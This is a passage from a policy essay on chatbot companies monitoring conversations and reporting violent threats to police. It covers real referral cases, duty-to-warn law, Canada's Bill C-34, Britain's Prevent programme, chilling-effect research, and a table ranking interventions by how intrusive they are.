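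OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to news reports on two cases. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other concerned a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of using ChatGPT for two months to talk about murdering his eight-year-old son and attacking officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The arrest may have saved the boy's life, but we can't know what would have happened without it.

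The lawyer also objected that OpenAI had handed over only the farmer's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. Police also lacked ChatGPT's replies in a Florida case that the Chinese technology site IT之家 described in *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and OpenAI informed the FBI. An officer who read two months of his messages saw signs of repeated rehearsal and planning. The man pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. His former girlfriend had saved many of his harassing messages to her, so the police did not have to rely on the chat alone.

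Companies should send the police both sides of a conversation. Without the chatbot's replies, an officer can't tell whether the user was answering a question, playing a part in a story the chatbot had suggested, or continuing after the chatbot had urged him to stop. Omitting the replies also hides any encouragement from the company's own product.

Police can also ask for a user's data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026. There were ten in the previous six months, and OpenAI disclosed data for one of them. The company therefore seems to alert the police to possible violence far more often than the police ask it for data in an emergency.

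*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases in which Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reported a user to the police. On a Friday in August 2026, a user claimed to have bought a gun and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company told San Francisco police the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man said he had been joking, and by early September police had neither arrested nor charged him. About six weeks after his messages, a Florida woman told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged her messages, reviewers read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. The sheriff said she had told investigators she used Claude as a diary.

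Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, complains that Anthropic's policies give no threshold for reporting and don't explain who decides or how fast. He doesn't argue that the company should have kept quiet. Speed matters as much as the threshold, since a report that takes four days is of little use against an attack planned for the weekend. Meta has long said in its rules for Facebook and Instagram that it works with police when it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm. That test is broader than OpenAI's because it does not mention imminence, but it was written for posts and messages between people.

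### The duty to warn

The lawsuits raise the question of whether OpenAI had a legal duty to tell anyone, which JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) calls uncertain under current law. It also notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized in April for the failure to report, but an apology doesn't establish that the company had a legal duty to do so.

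People generally have no duty under American common law to protect strangers from someone else's violence. The main exception for therapists comes from a killing in California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later he killed her.

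In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. They might have to warn the victim, tell the police or do something else. In the case, which people often cite as a reason to call the police, the psychologist had already called them, but no one had warned the person in danger. A chatbot company would find it hard to give that warning unless the user had named the intended victim.

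Courts and legislators have since limited the rule. In 1980 the same court found no duty to warn the public about a threat against nobody in particular, and California's statute now requires a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Texas's highest court rejected a duty to warn in 1999. In the same year, Canada's Supreme Court allowed professionals to break confidentiality when an identifiable person or group faces a clear, serious and imminent danger. OpenAI applied a similar test to the Tumbler Ridge account. Even a therapist might not have had a duty to act on the account's conversations if they contained no identifiable target.

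There is a reasonable case for extending the duty to chatbot companies. Some users confide in chatbots as they would in a therapist, and once reviewers have read a threat, the company knows about it just as a psychologist would. Altman has called for chats to have the same kind of privacy as conversations with a therapist, lawyer or doctor, according to Futurism. A therapist's confidentiality already has an exception for serious danger, so equal privacy would not rule out reports.

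But a therapist knows the patient, has clinical training and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week, while a reviewer reads part of a stranger's conversation, often without knowing whether any of it is true. A duty that depends on what a company knows would also reward companies for not monitoring their users. OpenAI faces these lawsuits partly because it monitored the account and had people read it, and a company with no monitoring could say it never knew. Any new duty should therefore require large services to do a minimum amount of monitoring, even though this would reduce users' privacy.

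A duty to warn can also backfire. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn increased homicides by about 5 percent. Patients may stop confiding violent thoughts if they expect a report, and therapists may avoid dangerous patients. Many other things affect a state's homicide rate, so the estimate is far from certain. Reporting chatbot users could have a similar effect if angry users moved to services that nobody monitors.

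### Laws that require companies to report

Canada's government responded to Tumbler Ridge with Bill C-34, which it introduced on 10 June 2026 (DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*, 2026). The bill would require companies to disclose their criteria for notifying the police. A new regulator would issue guidelines on when companies should tell the RCMP about content that may signal a future act causing death or serious harm (Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*). The government's description doesn't mention imminence, so the guidelines could set a lower threshold than OpenAI's. Penalties could reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, or 5 percent for offences (Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*).

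Section 51 of Bill C-34 would require chatbots to immediately interrupt a conversation in which a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in The Epoch Times, objects that companies would have to monitor everything to comply, and that the section would expose users to police review. An interruption that only ends the chat could also drive the user away, as a ban can.

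In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, even if the crime is only likely to happen. This threshold is also lower than OpenAI's. But the Act was written for services that store what users post, and it is unsettled how far it covers private conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, so it evidently accepts that the law covers some of what it does.

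Section 38B of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence for people to fail, without a reasonable excuse, to disclose information that they know or believe might help to prevent an act of terrorism. The law predates chatbots, and it is unclear how it would apply to a foreign company whose software flagged a chat that no employee had read. It also covers only terrorism, so a reviewer would have to judge the user's motive as well as the danger. Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to deal with illegal content but contains no general duty to report threats of violence to the police.

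American federal law lets communications providers disclose messages to the authorities in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, but does not require it. California and New York laws on AI companions require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. Neither state's law requires companies to tell the police when a user threatens someone else.

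### Prevent, Channel and other alternatives

A user who shows a worrying pattern but makes no credible threat may need help from someone other than the police. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced one option, which lets adult users choose a "trusted contact" who receives a notification when the user may need support. For the man with a grievance against a ministry, this could be his sister. But the feature is meant for people in distress, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name or may not want anyone to know.

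The best-known public system for people at risk of radicalization is Prevent, the part of Britain's counter-terrorism strategy that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. Schools, hospitals, councils and prisons have a legal duty to take part, and members of the public can also refer someone. Police officers assess each referral in England and Wales, so Prevent is not a complete alternative to the police. The most relevant cases go to Channel, where a panel led by the local council can offer mentoring, mental health care or help with housing and work. Channel is voluntary, and refusing it is not a crime.

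Prevent received 8,778 referrals in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, and about one in six became a Channel case. Relative to population, it received referrals at roughly 200 times the rate at which OpenAI reports its users to the police. Prevent accepts much weaker signs of danger, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests how many cases a chatbot company might pass on if it adopted a threshold that low. At Prevent's rate, a company with 1.2 billion weekly users would make more than 170,000 referrals a year.

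Nobody can say with confidence how well Channel works, because there seems to be no published evaluation comparing its participants with similar people who received no support. Two failures are well documented. Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the MP David Amess in 2021, had been through Channel years earlier, and a review later found that officials had closed his case too soon. Teachers referred Axel Rudakubana to Prevent three times before he murdered three girls in Southport in 2024. Officials closed each referral, and a review concluded that they had put too much weight on his lack of a clear ideology.

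Such reviews look only at failures, but Rudakubana's case shows that a programme that looks for an ideology may turn away people with muddled or personal motives. A chatbot company that refers a user therefore needs to find out whether anyone accepted the case. Critics of Britain's Prevent programme would add that a referral can itself do harm.

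## What monitoring and intervention cost other users

Almost everyone a chatbot company monitors to prevent an attack poses no threat, so these users suffer almost all the harm that monitoring does. Everyone monitored suffers minor harms, such as a loss of privacy, and a few people suffer harms that can be severe, such as a police visit.

### Loss of privacy

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82 percent of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. They ranked it as more sensitive than the contents of their emails and their religious or political views, but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. Respondents also rated how acceptable it would be for someone else to receive the data in various situations, and they were no more accepting when the purpose was to fight terrorism.

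They may not object to a company reporting a credible threat, which is a much narrower case. Defenders of monitoring can also reply that software scans most conversations without any person seeing them, but human reviewers do read the flagged ones. In the earlier example of a billion users, reviewers would open the conversations of about a million harmless people to see those of 90 future attackers.

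Monitoring also gives companies a reason to keep conversations longer. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) examined people who use general-purpose chatbots for their mental health, and found that most had never changed the default privacy settings. It recommends that chatbots store such conversations only briefly unless the user chooses otherwise. This would protect people in distress, but a company that deletes last month's conversations can't notice that a user has become more fixated since then. Companies could compromise by keeping only flagged conversations longer.

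### Self-censorship

People who think someone is watching may avoid lawful reading or speech, which researchers call a chilling effect. The best-known evidence comes from Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016). *Chilling Effects* compares Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the scale of American internet surveillance. It covers 32 months of traffic to 48 articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. Their average monthly views fell from 2.78 million to 2.25 million, or 19 percent.

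Penney fitted one line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after, to separate a sudden drop from a gradual trend. Views fell by just under 25 percent at the time of the leaks. They had been growing by about 41,000 a month, and afterward they declined by about 26,000 a month. Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15 percent of its views at the same time, so the general decline accounts for all but roughly 10 percentage points of the drop.

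The immediate drop is better established than the lasting decline. Penney's main results exclude the article on Hamas, which attracted huge numbers of readers during two conflicts in Gaza. With that article included, the immediate drop was larger, but the change in the later trend was not significant. Excluding it was reasonable, but the evidence for a lasting decline depends on that choice.

*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that found smaller effects. The researchers sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 news articles on sensitive subjects over six weeks, randomly choosing each time whether a participant received a version about companies or governments tracking people's data. After reading about tracking, participants were 0.17 points less comfortable, on a five-point scale, sharing an opinion on the subject online.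 The odds that they felt comfortable searching for information about it fell by 13 percent.

Some of this may have come from the articles rather than from a feeling of being watched, which rose by only 0.04 points. In one pair, the ordinary article covered American abortion bans, while the tracking version described women deleting period-tracking apps because of them. The tracking version makes the subject itself seem riskier. Festic and colleagues also list earlier studies that found little or no effect. In one study of more than seven million Facebook comments, Germany's law against online hate had almost no visible effect on how much people wrote or on their tone.

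The effect may be stronger for people with unpopular opinions. The Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* cites an experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff in which awareness of surveillance made people less willing to express minority political views online. If that holds for chatbots, monitoring would mostly silence lawful dissenters, since there are far more of them than attackers.

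The closest evidence on chatbots is about people who share an account. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), some of these people avoided certain topics or wrote less intimately because another user might read the chat. They worried more about friends and siblings than about strangers. A company's reviewer is a stranger, so users might censor themselves less, but a reviewer might also call the police, which few strangers sharing an account would do.

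On the whole, these studies suggest that monitoring makes some people more guarded, usually by a modest amount. Nobody seems to have measured this for chatbot users who know a company may report them. Even a modest effect matters if it silences the people who most need to talk.

### Harm to people wrongly reported

Britain's Prevent programme has the longest public record of what happens when institutions report people who might become extremists. The Independent describes a boy whose school referred him after he said he hoped it would "burn down". His mother's complaint of racial and religious discrimination was not upheld. She then told him to stop joking at school and keep his opinions to himself. Whether or not the referral was justified, he learned to say less to the adults who might have noticed a real problem.

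A Prevent referral also leaves a record. Rights & Security International, a campaign group, found that police automatically share Prevent data with many other government bodies. The data can include sensitive and possibly false information about someone's religion, opinions or mental health. A referred child and their parents usually don't know about the referral, so they can't correct the data.

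Officials judged that 80 percent of the cases in the 2025 statistics did not need support from Channel, which Amnesty International UK takes as evidence that Prevent is ineffective. But a referral that leads to no support isn't always a mistake, just as a doctor isn't necessarily wrong to order a scan that finds nothing. Officials have also closed cases they should have kept open, including that of the Southport murderer, Axel Rudakubana. The comparison with a scan only holds, however, if the check does little harm, and a secret police record kept on a child for years is much more harmful than a wasted hour at a hospital.

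A chatbot company's mistakes could be worse than a teacher's, because its reviewers can't ask the boy what he meant, and the police who receive the report may be in another country.

### Unequal treatment

Amnesty International UK reports that healthcare staff referred Muslims to Prevent eight times more than non-Muslims, and that some decisions rested on a "gut feeling". The foreword to *Delegitimising Counter-Terrorism* (2022), published by the centre-right think tank Policy Exchange, rejects the charge that Prevent unfairly targets Muslims. It notes that in 2020/21, 46 percent of referrals to Channel concerned far-right extremism and 22 percent concerned Islamist extremism.

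Both claims can be true because Muslims made up only about 6.5 percent of the population of England and Wales in the 2021 census. If all the Islamist referrals concerned Muslims and all the far-right ones concerned other people, Islamist referrals per Muslim would be about seven times as common as far-right referrals per non-Muslim (22 / 6.5 against 46 / 93.5).

A higher referral rate for Muslims doesn't by itself prove discrimination, because the threat may differ between groups. A better test is whether Channel panels accept a smaller share of the Muslims referred to them than of the other people referred. If they do, teachers and nurses are probably referring Muslims on weaker evidence. This test would still miss any prejudice the panels shared with the people making referrals.

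Amnesty's research is better evidence of how referrals go wrong than of how often they do, because people with a bad experience had more reason to take part. According to The London Economic, the charity met 51 people, including police officers and people directly affected, and received 4,685 responses to an online questionnaire. Prevent Watch's *Amnesty calls for Prevent strategy to be abolished over human rights abuses* quotes Amnesty's finding that some people were referred largely for non-violent political beliefs, which would be troubling even if such cases were uncommon.

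Software can also treat groups unequally. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same instructions for far-right and far-left posts, and it wrongly flagged some harmless far-right posts but no harmless far-left ones. A company using that classifier would send many more innocent conservatives than innocent socialists to its reviewers. But a classifier, unlike a nurse's gut feeling, can be tested on thousands of messages before anyone uses it.

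### A company's power to decide what is extreme

Under a politically neutral rule, a company would judge a message by what it says about violence, whatever cause the violence is meant to serve. It can check for neutrality by changing only the target in a message. The chatbot and the classifier should respond the same way if the man who believes a ministry ruined him writes the same words about a bank, a mosque or a political party.

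That check works well for threats but less well for opinions. Many people approve of armed resistance to a dictatorship, so justifying violence isn't always extreme. Wanting less immigration is an ordinary political view, although people who hate migrants also hold it. A chatbot that treats that view as a warning sign is taking a political side, but one that never disputes anything political would leave antisemitic conspiracy theories unchallenged.

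More precise detection makes it harder to avoid flagging harmless users. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, argue that general safeguards detect obvious names and slogans but miss the different ways jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and nihilists use AI. They want developers to test for each type separately. This would probably catch more extremists, but developers would have to decide which symbols, jokes and phrases belong to each movement, and harmless people use many of them too.

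Czerwinsky and Macdonald recommend that AI companies and social media platforms share warning signals. Sharing general trends does little harm, but if companies shared the names of suspected users, one company's mistake could shut a person out of several services.

The best argument for letting companies write the rules is that someone has to. A chatbot trained without any policy on extremism would still have picked up a slant from its training text, and a government that wrote the rules could use them against its opponents. With few changes, a system that finds aggrieved extremists could find aggrieved dissidents. A UN study published in June 2026, reported by Computer Weekly, examined digital surveillance that targeted human rights defenders, journalists and others in 84 countries.

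Outsiders can at least watch for changes in moderation rules. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), for example, tracks how models handle social issues over time. Companies should make this easier by publishing their definitions of extremism and announcing any changes.

### Where venting ends and risk begins

Even specialists disagree about when angry talk becomes a concern. Jankowicz asked Mackenzie Rice, who works on the Elevate benchmark, how to answer critics who see such work as censorship of people who are only venting. Rice said that people in the workshops that set the scoring criteria had disagreed about this, and so had the human evaluators who applied the criteria. Rice called the benchmark a first attempt at drawing the boundaries and didn't think it had got them perfectly right.

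Those evaluators were judging a chatbot's replies, and nobody lost an account or was visited by police because of a wrong verdict. A company's reviewers have to judge the user, usually with less time. When they disagree, the company should choose the milder response. If two out of three reviewers see a risk in what the man wrote about the ministry, that is a good reason for the chatbot to ask him what he means, but not for anyone to call the police.

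### Freedom of thought and freedom of expression

International law protects thought more strongly than speech. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most countries have joined, a state may restrict expression if the restriction is based in law and necessary for a purpose such as national security or protecting other people's rights, but it may not interfere with thought for any purpose. *Toward an International Agenda to Protect the Forum Internum* (2022) calls this protected inner space by its traditional Latin name, the *forum internum*, and distinguishes it from the outward expression of thought.

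The law does little to define the boundary between the two. In a 2021 UN report, Ahmed Shaheed, then the special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, wrote that the scope of freedom of thought remained largely undeveloped and poorly understood. The human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe has since published a brief on AI and freedom of thought (ODIHR, 2026), but it does not cover surveillance.

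A private chat could be considered thought rather than expression, because a person typing to a chatbot may be working out what he believes, as he might in a diary, and may never mean to tell anyone. But he has also put the thought into words and sent them to a company whose program answers, which is a reason to consider it expression. Courts would probably treat a chat as expression that also deserves privacy. Treating it as expression seems right for threats, because a threat can lead to harm whether he makes it to a friend or a chatbot.

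Using months of chats to work out what someone believes seems less right than arresting him for threatening an official, which would be acting on his words. If police put a man on a list because software had scored his ideology as 80 percent extremist, they would be acting on something close to his thoughts, even though he had typed every word the software read.

Freedom of thought also bears on how a chatbot tries to change minds. A chatbot that openly disputes a conspiracy theory is doing what a book or a friend might do. Steering users' political opinions without telling them is much harder to defend, even if the new opinions are better. The treaty binds states, so a company acting on its own is mostly bound by its contracts and privacy law. The treaty does apply when a state requires companies by law to monitor chats.

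### Whether watched users go elsewhere

Users who feel watched might move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, where they could receive far more high-risk replies. Dukić and colleagues found that about one in 30 replies from the mainstream systems they tested was high-risk, compared with nine in ten from Gab's Arya. Suppose a company eliminated every high-risk reply, but its methods drove one in 27 of its extremist users to a chatbot like Arya. If those users kept chatting as much as before, they would receive as many high-risk replies as all the company's extremist users used to.

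This is a deliberately bad case. Many people who left would choose another mainstream service, and Arya's answers opposed violence in the tests. But it shows that a company can't judge its safeguards only by what happens on its own service.

Some evidence from outside chatbots suggests that people switch services when they feel watched. Festic and colleagues cite a study by Rosso and others, which found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track people, rose significantly after the Snowden leaks. Most of those people were presumably ordinary users who wanted privacy. The New York University study of militant sympathizers who moved to Telegram is more relevant, but it concerns stricter moderation of social media. No published study seems to have followed users after a chatbot company banned them or announced that it would report threats.

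Habit discourages people from switching to another chatbot. If most people never change their privacy settings, many will also stay with a chatbot they distrust, particularly if it remembers years of their conversations. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account with the same company after it banned the first. Committed extremists may be more willing to switch than lonely people who have grown attached to a companion chatbot.

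Others might stop confiding in anyone. For a man who had told only a chatbot about his violent thoughts, that would remove the last chance that someone might respond to them. He might instead talk to his sister, which would be better than telling a chatbot or no one. It is not known which outcome is more common, but a company could learn something about it by asking users who leave.

### Comparing the measures

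The table ranks the main measures by how deeply each intrudes on the people it affects.

| Measure | Effect on the user | Safeguards it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better default replies | Changes the answers everyone receives but singles nobody out | Published tests, including the same message with different political targets |
| Offer of a helpline or other service | Responds to what the user has just written, and he can decline | Notice of whether the service may contact the police; independent trials |
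| Automated scanning over time | Exposes everyone's conversations to software and requires storage | Clear notice, short storage, outside audits of errors by ideology and language |
| Human review | Lets a stranger read private conversations | A record of who read what, a second reader for close cases, published counts |
| Suspension or ban | Removes a service the user may depend on | Reasons, and an appeal to someone who did not make the decision |
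| Referral to a prevention programme | Creates a record with a public body | Consent unless there is a credible threat; a way to correct and delete the record |
| Report to the police | May lead to a search or an arrest | A published threshold, both sides of the conversation, later notice to the user, published counts and outcomes |

The measures would rank differently by the number of people they affect. Scanning affects every user, while companies report very few users to the police. Better default replies affect each person the least, but they give a company its widest influence over public opinion. They therefore need published tests, even though no one has a complaint to make.

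A company should use the mildest measure likely to work and demand stronger evidence about the individual before each harsher one. It can improve its replies and offer help without evidence that a user is dangerous, but it should report a user to the police only when there is a credible threat. Dukić and colleagues also recommend that companies develop responses besides refusing requests and closing accounts. A company that can only do those two things or call the police will sometimes do too little and sometimes far too much.

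Notifying the user is the hardest safeguard to apply when a company reports him to the police. Telling him at once could warn an attacker or provoke someone who is already desperate, but never telling him would repeat one of the worst features of Prevent. A reasonable rule would be to tell him once the police say it is safe, with a fixed date by which the company must ask them again.

An appeal can still limit the damage after a police visit. If a reported user turns out to have been quoting from his own novel, for example, the company should restore his account, tell the police that its report was wrong and ask them to delete it. Auditors should also read a random sample of reports, because many people won't appeal, and some will never learn that they were reported.

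Published counts of police referrals need to include outcomes. If OpenAI also reported how many of the people it referred were cleared by the police, and how many users its reviewers looked into and dismissed, outsiders could begin to estimate how many harmless people are reviewed or referred for each dangerous one the company finds.
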